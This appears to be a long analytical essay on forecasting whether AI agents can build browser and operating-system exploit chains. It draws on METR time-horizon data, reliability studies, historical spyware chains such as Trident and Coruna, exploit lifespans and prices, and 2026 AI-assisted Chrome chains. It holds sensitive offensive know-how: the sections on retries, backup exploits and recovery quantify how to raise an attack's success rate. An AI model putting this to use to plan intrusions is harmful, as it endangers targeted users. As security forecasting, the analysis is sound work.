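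An agent needs about 98% success per step to complete 32 equal steps half the time, so forecasts for long chains depend on the high-success part of the curve, which nobody can measure well. The 50% horizon can even fall when an agent becomes more reliable on short tasks. In METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices, an analyst changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. An agent that fails less often on short steps would surely be better at long chains, but a forecaster who looked only at the 50% horizon would have concluded the opposite.

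In the newest work, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) questions whether Hamilton's result is evidence of what happens during a task. Zhao proved that a logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less can always arise from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. As in the example of easy and hard targets, harder tasks account for most of the early failures, so the average hazard falls even if it is constant for every task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao also showed that the same curve is compatible with a hazard that rises within each task.

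Repeated runs of the same task help separate these explanations because they show how much tasks differ. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, none of the main analyses showed a falling hazard. For all five leading models in the older data set, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. The newer data were less clear, and the rising pattern disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. This interpretation also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be on their own. Zhao tested this assumption separately and found that it does not always hold.

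For now, the half-life model is a convenient rule of thumb near the 50% horizon. Nobody has established that agents become more or less reliable as they get further into a task.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes a 2-minute task 95% of the time should complete a 30-minute task only about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The time a step takes a person is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for an agent, at least for shorter steps.

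The horizon also depends on the type of work. METR's January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Peters (2025) applied the method to offensive security tasks and found a much shorter horizon than METR's for software at the time. A forecaster therefore cannot look up a single horizon for an attack that combines several types of work.

The human time for a whole attack may not be the right task length to use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks done 1,000 times, because people could divide them up and work in parallel. A long task, in METR's sense, is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. Some attacks are like that, while others are closer to a series of routine jobs. The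 product rule applies to both kinds if every part has to succeed, but METR's curve describes only coherent long tasks.

Longer horizons are also becoming harder to measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report the same difficulty with the capabilities that matter for AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

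### How a long run affects each step

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's success rate on a simple step stays constant over many steps. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. However, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the original group, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The success rate on each turn fell as the run went on.

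To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while very large ones stayed almost perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 dropped for both large and small models. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its history contains its own mistakes. They also found it in three more realistic tests of agents.

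Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more in a single turn. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, added up more than 2,100 numbers at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models have since been replaced. The researchers acknowledge that doing well on such a task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions.

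In a strict chain, self-conditioning would make no difference, because the first error ends the attempt. But many errors in an attack don't end it. A command fails or a guess turns out wrong, and the agent continues with the mistake in its history. Self-conditioning could then lower its chance of success on each later step.

Zhao's experiments show that steps can get harder even without earlier mistakes. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, worked through a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, going from 48 to 96 steps cut success on the shared steps by about 32 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most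 of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

Restarting from a correct intermediate result returned the error rate for the second half to that of a short task. An agent may therefore do better if it can divide a long job into short ones and check the result of each. Some steps of an attack have such a check, such as trying a stolen password to see if it works, but others don't, such as deciding which of many machines is worth attacking.

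The evidence comes from two small models and one artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading agents. But its direction suggests that tests of isolated steps could overstate an agent's success rates on the same steps in a long attack.

### Retries

An agent can often try a step again. If each try succeeds with probability 0.9 and the tries are independent, two tries give

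1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99

With one try per step, a chain of 32 such steps succeeds 3% of the time. With two, it succeeds 72% of the time.

Retrying a failed step is much more effective than restarting the whole chain. In this illustration, an attacker who makes up to ten complete attempts, with one try per step, succeeds about 29% of the time and makes more than 80 tries at individual steps on average. An attacker who can try each step a second time needs only about 30 tries on average and succeeds far more often, because a failed try doesn't erase earlier progress. Retrying a step works only if the agent can tell that the step has failed, and if the failure hasn't alerted anyone or broken the target.

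The bigger assumption is that outcomes are independent. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a single run succeeds half the time on that last group, a second run raises overall success from 50% to about 58%, whereas independent runs would raise it to 75%. Unlimited runs would raise it to at most 67%.

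The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. An agent that lacks a piece of knowledge will usually still lack it on the next try.

Retries within a single attack differ from these separate runs because the agent can see what went wrong. It may learn from an error message what to change, making the second try more likely to succeed, but if it is prone to self-conditioning, the failure may make the second try less likely to succeed. A forecaster also has to check whether a published per-step rate already includes retries. It does if the testers counted a step as completed whenever the agent eventually got through it, and adding retries again would count them twice.

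### Recovery and other routes

Recovering from an error is harder than retrying a step when the error isn't obvious. An agent may write down the wrong address for a machine and not notice until ten steps later. To recover, it has to realise something is wrong, work out where the mistake happened, and go back.

Suppose an agent makes an error on 10% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five. Its effective failure rate is then 2% per step, and its chance of completing 32 steps rises from 3% to 52%. The agent is no better at any step on the first try, so a test that scored only first tries would not detect the improvement. Progress in recovery might therefore raise end-to-end success rates faster than one would predict from scores on single tasks. But that progress may be difficult to achieve. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to check their own answers did not fully prevent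 self-conditioning.

Under the OR formula for attack graphs, alternative routes also raise the end-to-end rate, by an amount that depends on which step they bypass. In the earlier example of 31 easy steps and one with probability 0.5, a second, independent way past the hard step, also with probability 0.5, would raise the chance of completing the chain from 37% to 55%. The same extra route around one of the easy steps would add less than half a percentage point.

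## The historical record of browser and kernel exploit chains

Past attacks can supply some of the numbers for the formulas above. Researchers have published lists of exploited vulnerabilities and detailed accounts of several chains. These give a fair idea of how many links attackers have needed and how long the links lasted, but much less information about how often attackers failed.

### What the public lists record

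*0day "In the Wild"* is a spreadsheet in which Google's Project Zero research team lists zero-days detected in real attacks on users. Each row is one vulnerability, so a single chain often appears as several rows with the same discovery date. When Project Zero introduced the list, it calculated that, on average, a new entry appeared every 17 days and vendors took 15 days to patch a vulnerability under active attack.

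In July 2020, Stone (2020) announced that the team would also publish root-cause notes on individual zero-days. The template, which CVE North Stars' *Google Project Zero Root Cause Analysis Template* reproduces, has fields for the affected versions, the code change that introduced the bug, the first patched version, and whether the analyst had the exploit. A forecaster can use these details to work out how long a flaw was present before the vendor fixed it.

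Google's threat intelligence group publishes a yearly review with broader counts. In the latest edition, Charrier and colleagues report these totals, in which the mobile and operating-system rows overlap:

| Zero-days exploited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Operating systems, desktop and mobile | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Mobile devices | 17 | 9 | 15 |

Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, or at most eight zero-days. Products made for organisations accounted for 43, up from 36 in 2024. SecurityWeek's *Google* reports 25 in Microsoft's products, 11 in Google's and 8 in Apple's.

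CISA publishes its catalogue for a different purpose, to tell organisations what to patch. It includes n-days, and federal civilian agencies have to fix every entry by a set date. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for listing a vulnerability: it has a CVE number (a public identifier), there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and there is a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as exploitation, such as running exploit code against a decoy or a machine that isn't vulnerable. The catalogue doesn't separate failures from successes, so an entry shows only that someone made a real attempt.

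All these lists include only the zero-days that someone detected. The number of known zero-days fell from 69 in 2021 to 41 in 2022, which could mean that software had become safer or that attackers had become better at hiding. Google (2023) warned that such counts reveal little about the state of security. Google Project Zero calls the detection rate a key unknown and thinks it probably differs too much between phones and desktop computers for anyone to compare them using the list.

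### Documented chains

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received two text messages with links that promised secrets about tortured detainees. Instead of clicking, he forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) reports that opening a link on the researchers' own iPhone installed spyware that appeared to be Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments.

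The chain, which the researchers named Trident, used three vulnerabilities. One let the attacker run code in the browser, one revealed where the kernel was in memory, and one gave the attacker control of the kernel. Apple patched all three about two weeks after Mansoor received the first message. NSO had been using them for several years, according to Dark Reading's *Multiple Apple iOS Zero-Days Enabled Firm To Spy On Targeted iPhone Users*.

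*In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 1* (Beer, 2019) describes the oldest of one group's five iPhone exploit chains, which was probably in use from September 2016. Three of the five chains each needed only one kernel vulnerability, which the attackers could reach directly from inside the browser's sandbox. Beer's evidence suggests that the group could attack fully patched iPhones for at least two years.

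Operation Triangulation, which researchers uncovered in 2023, began with an iMessage and didn't need the victim to click on anything. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, identified four zero-days, which affected message attachment handling, the Safari browser engine, the kernel, and a hardware-based memory protection. The Stack's *Kaspersky burns 11,000 line NSA exploit* describes the whole operation as a 14-step attack, which is far more steps than zero-days.

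Paganini (2023) reports in *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature* that Kaspersky's researchers discovered this long-running campaign while monitoring the Wi-Fi network for their company's mobile devices. The attackers had deleted the malicious attachments, so Kaspersky traced them through weaker signs in phone backups, such as an empty attachment folder that had recently changed. Apple then patched the four vulnerabilities and blocked the attackers' use of an undocumented hardware feature.

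A more recent case, Coruna, is a kit of several chains. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists 23 exploits that form five full chains against iPhone software released between September 2019 and December 2023:

| Barrier | Purpose of the barrier | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Browser engine | Handles code from web pages | 5 |
| Pointer authentication | Detects tampering with the memory addresses a program uses | 5 |
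| Browser sandbox | Limits what a compromised browser can reach | 2 |
| Kernel | Controls memory and hardware | 6 |
| Page protection | Guards some memory even from an attacker in the kernel | 5 |

Judging by the versions that each exploit covers, an attack on a particular version needed about four or five of them.

Google's researchers captured parts of an exploit chain from the Coruna kit in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the kit against people in Ukraine. The researchers obtained the complete kit only after a criminal group in China used it carelessly, putting it on many fake financial websites.

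Apple had patched all the vulnerabilities by the time Google saw Coruna exploit them, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). One patch was 13 months old in February 2025. CISA ordered federal agencies to fix three of the flaws in March 2026, so a vulnerability can enter CISA's catalogue long after attackers start using it. In Google's list, 11 of the 23 exploits have no CVE number, which would keep the flaws behind them out of the catalogue.

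Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a newer iPhone exploit chain that several groups used between November 2025 and March 2026. One place Google found it was a fake Snapchat website aimed at people in Saudi Arabia. DarkSword exploits six vulnerabilities, but two are alternative ways into the browser, so one attack needs at most five. The other four get the attacker past pointer authentication, out of the sandbox and to higher privileges. Google reported the vulnerabilities to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had patched all six by the release of iOS 26.3.

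Such chains would be hard to reconstruct from yearly counts. The links of the Android chain through the graphics process, described earlier, have CVE numbers from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Charrier and colleagues also report a three-link chain against a SonicWall remote-access appliance, in which the first two links were n-days and only the last was a zero-day. A forecaster who estimated chain length from one year's list of zero-days would count one link in each case.

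### What prices reveal about cost

Zerodium, a company that bought exploits, paid $1 million for an iPhone chain similar to Trident in November 2015, according to Citizen Lab. Published prices may be too low. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes a research firm that told RAND, a US research organisation, that its own prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list. According to the same passage, the buyer often sets the price, regardless of how long the exploit took to develop.

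Bug bounties are rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws in their products. eWeek's *Apple Patches iOS Zero-Day Flaws Exploited to Attack Activist* notes that Apple announced its own programme in the same month that Trident became public. A vendor pays for a report so that it can fix the flaw, while a broker's customer pays for a flaw that stays unfixed. The same flaw can therefore have two different prices, and neither measures the work needed to find it.

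An attacker who wants lasting access also has to pay to replace exploits that stop working. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million. Their model includes the software that attackers install after getting in, and they describe its unit costs as rough estimates meant to demonstrate the method, so I would not divide the total by the number of weapons to get the price of one link in an exploit chain.

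Prices are also a poor early warning of AI progress. They might fall if AI made exploits cheaper to develop, but they would also fall if buyers lost interest or someone resold old stock. Google's researchers suspect that the Coruna exploit kit spread through a market for "second hand" exploits. A group that buys such a kit doesn't need the skills to build it, so the original price is a poor guide to who can use the chain later.

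### How long links last

The most detailed data on private exploits come from a research group whose work RAND treated as a stand-in for a government's. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presents RAND's analysis of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The underlying vulnerabilities had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before they became public. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years, and another quarter more than 9.53.

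A constant hazard would produce roughly these figures. With an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the vulnerabilities would become public within 2.0 years, and a quarter would last longer than 9.6. If a chain has *n* such links and they become public independently, the expected time until the chain loses one is

*L* = 6.9 / *n* years

That gives 2.3 years for a chain of three links and 1.4 years for a chain of five. Longer chains are harder to build, and they also break sooner unless the attacker has spare exploits. But the links don't really become public independently. When researchers catch a whole chain in use, as they did with Trident, the vendor can patch every link at once.

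RAND also estimated how often someone else rediscovers a vulnerability and makes it public. The rate was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.7% over a year and 40% over the full 14 years. The yearly rate is well below the 13% that a constant hazard with an average lifetime of 6.9 years would imply. RAND calculated it as a median across successive intervals, removing vulnerabilities that had become public before starting each new interval, so it isn't interchangeable with the average lifetime in a forecast.

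These numbers probably do not apply to a modern phone or browser. Ablon warns that the results generalise only to similar collections. Only 25 of the exploits were client-side, and only 14 of the vulnerabilities were in Apple products. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND measured how often flaws become public, while critics of government stockpiles worry more about rivals who find the same flaws and keep them secret.

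Brown, from the exploit seller Exodus, disputed the lifespan figure in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. In Brown's experience, exploits last from one month to three years, with an average of about a year. At that average, the same formula implies that a three-link chain would lose a link after about four months.

Tierney and colleagues found even shorter times in public data. The median was 63 days for desktop software including browsers, 82 for desktop operating systems and 91 for mobile devices. It was 510 days for organisations' IT infrastructure, though that category had only ten cases. They measured from the last major software release before the flaw was discovered until the patch, because the date a flaw entered the code is usually unknown. A flaw that survived several major releases would look much younger than it was.

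For each link in a current browser or phone chain, a lifespan of one year seems a better starting guess than seven, though the evidence is one seller's experience. AI could shorten lifespans further. Charrier and colleagues expect it to help both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities faster. If the two sides search the same code with similar models, they may also find the same flaws more often than RAND's data suggests.

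An attacker's capability can last much longer than any of its exploit chains, because the attacker can replace lost links. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that a quarter of the zero-days detected that year were closely related to vulnerabilities that were already public. Incomplete patches had left attackers with less work to do. Google Project Zero (2021) also described a group whose chains had interchangeable parts. Coruna's five browser exploits cover successive ranges of iPhone software versions, which suggests that its developers kept replacing the browser link.

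### Longer chains or different targets

Trident needed three vulnerabilities in 2016, Triangulation needed four, and a DarkSword attack can use five. Coruna and DarkSword also had to bypass pointer authentication, which Trident didn't face. This is consistent with new defences forcing attackers to use longer chains, but a few famous cases from different attackers can't establish a trend. Coruna's chains for the newest software don't seem to need more exploits than its chains for the oldest.

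The yearly counts are also ambiguous. Charrier and colleagues attribute the 2025 rise in mobile zero-days partly to longer chains. But researchers also recovered more complete chains that year, after sometimes finding only one link in the past. Better recovery would raise the count even if attackers' chains had stayed the same length.

There is some evidence that attackers have moved from browsers to enterprise products. Browsers' share of zero-days has fallen sharply since 2021 and 2022, while enterprise products' share reached a record 48% in 2025. About half of those enterprise zero-days were in security and networking products, which state espionage groups concentrated on. Many of these products sit at the edge of a network and can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder. Charrier and colleagues think the fall in browser zero-days suggests that browser defences are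 working, but also that attackers have become harder to observe.

Attackers have also changed which parts of a device they target. All of the browser sandbox escapes that Google's researchers identified in 2025 used components of the operating system or hardware, and none relied on a general flaw in the sandbox itself. Separately, a single flaw in an image-processing service on Samsung phones could expose all of a user's photos and videos, though the researchers did not confirm that anyone had used it as a zero-day.

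When defences improve, attackers probably either find a way through them or switch to an easier target, depending on what they want. A surveillance company's customer usually wants access to a particular person's phone, so the company has to get through that phone's defences. A spy who wants a company's files can attack either an employee's browser or a neglected appliance, so better browser defences alone may not protect the company.

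### The missing failures

To estimate a success rate, one needs both the successes and the attempts. Google's *How we protect users from 0-day attacks* describes zero-days as having a high rate of success but gives no figure. Suppose researchers detect ten successful attacks. The expected number of detections is

detected successes = attempts × success rate × detection rate

Ten detections could come from 20 attempts that all succeeded, half of which were detected, or from 1,000 attempts of which 10% succeeded and 10% of those successes were detected. We can't tell from the detections alone which is closer to the truth.

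Attackers also try to hide their failures. According to documents that Citizen Lab attributes to NSO, Pegasus checked whether it had a suitable chain before attacking a device. If the infection failed, the browser opened a harmless website to avoid making the target suspicious. One program that attackers installed with DarkSword deleted crash logs, which might have revealed that something had gone wrong.

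Google Threat Intelligence Group found faults in the code that one group used to deliver DarkSword. At one point the code sent the exploit for one version of the iPhone's software to phones running other versions. Some of those attacks presumably failed, but nobody has published how many. The attempt on Mansoor also failed, but because of a person's actions, not a defence in the phone. Citizen Lab then opened a link and saw the chain work, though a chain that works only half the time would still have a 50% chance of succeeding in a single test.

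When several groups use the same exploit chain, each use isn't independent evidence of how hard the chain is to build. In the campaigns that Google described, one surveillance company probably developed three of the four exploits and sold them to two government-backed groups. Counting each group as a separate success would overstate how many attackers could develop such exploits themselves.

Forecasters also have to distinguish the chance of building a chain from the chance that a finished chain works on a suitable device. A finished chain might work nearly every time even if most attempts to build one fail. For an AI agent that has to find and develop its own exploits, the chance of building the chain matters more, and the historical record is weakest on this point. Ablon reports that the research group developed more than 70% of its exploits within 31 days, but that figure covers only the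 exploits it finished. To estimate a success rate, a forecaster would also need to know how many exploits the group started and abandoned.

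## AI systems that build browser and operating-system exploit chains

In 2026, several teams used AI to build exploit chains against real browsers and operating systems, and some published how much time and money it took. These figures are better evidence than past attacks of how hard a chain is to build, but most of the accounts describe only successful attempts. Benchmarks also count failures, but only on tasks their designers selected.

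### Finding, exploiting and joining

To build a chain, an attacker has to find a vulnerability at each security boundary, turn each one into a working exploit, and join the exploits. A model can be good at one of these steps and poor at the others.

AI models seem to have first become good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser over two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

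VPN Central's *Cloudflare says Anthropic’s Mythos Preview can build working exploit chains* describes the internet company's experience with AI models. According to Cloudflare, earlier leading models could often spot a possible flaw and explain why it looked dangerous, but they often failed to finish the exploit chain or prove that an attacker could reach the flaw. Cloudflare found that Claude Mythos Preview could build chains out of smaller pieces and write code to test its own findings.

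*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) described the model as strikingly capable at security tasks when Anthropic announced it in April. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) later explained that Anthropic's researchers worried less about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn flaws into parts of exploits and combine those parts into complete attacks. The model built working exploits for more than half of 40 selected n-days in the Linux kernel, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. If the selection favoured flaws that looked exploitable, the rate for kernel flaws in general would be lower.

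The largest published numbers are for finding vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and identified 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them high- or critical-severity. Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed over 90%. That is a low false-alarm rate, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could exploit, let alone combine into a chain.

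For a chain of *n* links, a forecaster can write the probability of building the whole chain as

*P* = (*f*₁ × *e*₁) × (*f*₂ × *e*₂) × … × (*f*ₙ × *e*ₙ) × *j*

Here *f* is the probability of finding a suitable vulnerability at a boundary, *e* is the probability of exploiting it, and *j* is the probability of joining the finished exploits. As before, each is conditional on the earlier successes. A model that attempts three links with *f* = 0.9, *e* = 0.5 and *j* = 0.5 would build the chain about 5% of the time. Raising *f* to 1 would increase that to only 6%, while raising *e* to 0.9 instead would increase it to 27%.

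### What the chains achieved

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that an unreleased research model built over a few months. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) sets out what each one did and when the vendor fixed it:

| Target | Result | What the attacker needs | Fix |
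|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | The user opens a web page | October 20 |
| Safari | Reads data from other sites where the user is signed in | The user opens a web page | June 29 |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The phone itself | Fixed, according to Anthropic; no public record found |
| Windows server | Crashes the server and can keep it down | The server accepts a certain kind of connection | April |
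| Linux server | Runs commands with full control | The server accepts a certain kind of connection | October 15 |

The five results would vary widely in value to an attacker. The Linux attack gives complete control of a server without a password or any action by a user, while the Windows attack only stops a server from working. The Safari attack could expose someone's email or bank account but doesn't take over the device. The list also uses "chain" more loosely than forecasters should. The Chrome chain used four vulnerabilities, but The Hacker News gives only one CVE number each for the Windows and Linux attacks, so those two may have used just one vulnerability each.

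The Chrome result is the closest to the browser chains in the historical record. The exploit worked on an ordinary Mac within seconds of a page loading and opened the Calculator app, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker could run any program. Anthropic also reported 62 Chrome flaws that have since received CVE numbers and fixes. All were high-severity or critical, and 13 were sandbox escapes.

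Outsiders can check part of this. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes, although Google's release notes don't do so for all 62 flaws, and the public record for the Windows flaw doesn't include who found it. It is harder to establish how much the model did on its own. The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying that the work took "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but notes that Anthropic doesn't say what people did at each step. The extent of human help matters more to a forecaster than the number of chains, because a person who did more than choose the target, for example by getting the agent past a dead end, completed one of the steps for it.

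### Time, money and human help

*Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how XBOW, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to build a three-link Chrome exploit chain between August 2 and 7, 2026. When a user opened a web page, the chain ran code on a Windows computer outside Chrome's sandbox. Google paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward for a Chrome exploit and the first at that level under rules it had introduced in April. XBOW estimates from its usage logs that the AI charges came to about $40,000.

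Dolan-Gavitt thinks that before language models, the same job would have taken a team of four about six to nine months. In calendar time, six days is 30 to 45 times faster. However, The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW set itself the challenge in January and that its first full Chrome chain took two months. By August, the researchers knew the target and had already completed the process once, so the two-month figure is probably a better guide for a skilled team starting out with AI. It implies a speed-up of 3 to 4.5 times. Both speed-ups are calculated from one practitioner's estimate of the time needed without AI, not a measurement.

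XBOW split the job into parallel campaigns with narrower goals instead of asking one agent for a finished chain. The agents searched the source code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the exploits. The researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which pieces to join. The case is therefore good evidence that agents can do much of the work needed to find and exploit vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence about whether they can join the pieces into a chain, because people made the main decisions at that step.

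Google already knew about one of the vulnerabilities in an early version of the chain. XBOW had prepared backups and made the parts replaceable, so it swapped in another. If, for example, each of three exploits has an 80% chance of remaining usable until the chain is finished, the chance that all three do is 51%, or 88% with one independent backup for each. A team that uses AI to produce spare exploits cheaply can therefore complete chains much more often than its success rate on any single exploit would suggest.

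Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a slower project, a five-link Chrome chain that took three months. Its researchers found the first flaw in March 2026 and had a reliable exploit by early June. They used AI tools from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for most of the work, and collected $117,000 in rewards from Google. The project took about 15 times as many calendar days as XBOW's, but its chain had two more links, the team worked on it part-time, and its AI tools were a few months older. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

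Chains made from known flaws are cheaper. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), a researcher had Claude Opus write an exploit for the copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. That copy was nine major versions out of date. The exploit took a week, $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of the researcher's time. Targeting an old browser with public vulnerabilities removes most of the work of finding flaws, so this result is weak evidence about attacks on an up-to-date browser.

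This case shows how hard it is to convert human help into a success rate. The researcher spent those 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. Suppose a model reaches five dead ends in a project and has a 30% chance of escaping each one by itself. It would finish about 0.2% of such projects alone and all of them with an expert who always rescued it, yet a report that the AI did nearly all the work on a successful project could still be true.

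The need for an expert also affects who can use these methods. XBOW's researchers already knew how to judge whether an agent's exploit made sense. A novice with the same $40,000 might have spent much of it on unproductive searching. None of these projects tested novices, so they are better evidence of how much AI helps a skilled team than of how much it helps an unskilled attacker.

### When the flaws were fixed

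All of these companies worked in the lab, and neither Anthropic nor XBOW reports any use of its chains against real users. XBOW finished its chain on August 7. Google fixed one of the chain's flaws on August 25 and another on September 3, 18 and 27 days after XBOW finished, and fixed the third in the same series of Chrome updates. Anthropic published its account a week after the fix for its Chrome chain and 12 days after the fix for Linux.

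Chrome downloads updates automatically, but they take effect only when the user restarts the browser, so some users remain exposed for a while after a fix is released. In June 2026, Anthropic tested how much a published fix helps an attacker. Its researchers gave models the public code changes for 18 patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. The models could use ordinary programming tools but not the internet. The researchers had them attack the engine outside the full browser because that makes it easier to verify whether an exploit works.

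This design measures exploitation but not the other two abilities. The researchers had already located each flaw for the model, and success would complete only one link of the chain, because an attacker who controls the engine still has to escape the browser. The researchers sensibly chose the engine because it is the most common entry point in real browser chains, but a forecaster would need separate numbers for the other links.

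### Benchmarks for exploitation

ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley and several partners, covers more kinds of software. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability:

| Group | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, from 161 projects | 520 | 58% |
| V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | 21% |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 21% |

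The tasks include common defences that a real exploit would have to get past, so that security teams can see how well those defences work against AI. The ordinary programs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software by feeding it unusual inputs. An attacker looking for new flaws would face a different mix of flaws, because automated testing is better at finding some kinds than others.

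An overall ExploitGym score depends mostly on tasks involving ordinary programs. An agent that solved half of those tasks and none of the others would score 29%, but would be no use for the V8 or kernel step of a browser chain. The separate scores for each group are therefore more useful for forecasting. Multiplying the V8 score by the kernel score still wouldn't give the success rate of a chain from a web page to the kernel, because it omits the browser's outer sandbox, and an attacker inside that sandbox may not be able to reach a given kernel flaw.

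The security company Irregular sorts the tasks in its FrontierCyber benchmark into four levels of difficulty. Two OpenAI models achieved these scores:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra at least doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on every difficulty level below Elite. But the levels don't match well with how hard the tasks were for the models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Chance could explain some of this if the levels contain few tasks. Human judgements of difficulty may also be a poor guide to how well AI will do, as with the METR tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes.

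The zeros on Elite tasks are hard to interpret. A model that fails ten independent tasks could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. A zero also doesn't distinguish a model that failed at the start of a task from one that failed just before the end. GPT-6 Astra may have got much further than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a forecaster who saw only the scores would conclude that nothing had changed. Partial credit for each completed link would give earlier warning.

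GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model XBOW used. It solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks at every level of FrontierCyber and none of the Elite tasks, but it produced a top-paid Chrome exploit chain after two months of practice and six days of expert direction. A low benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't contribute to a serious attack. The score may describe fairly well what an agent can do alone but badly underestimate what it can do when directed by experts with $40,000 to spend.

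### Estimating the rate for each link

A published success puts only a loose limit on the success rate. Suppose XBOW's six-day campaign had been a single attempt, chosen in advance. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate from 5% to 100%. If the chain had three equally hard links, the success rate per link could be anywhere from 37% to 100%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. The actual evidence is weaker because companies are more likely to write about projects that succeed. Anthropic's five results, for example, would indicate a much higher success rate if the model had attempted six targets than if it had attempted 60.

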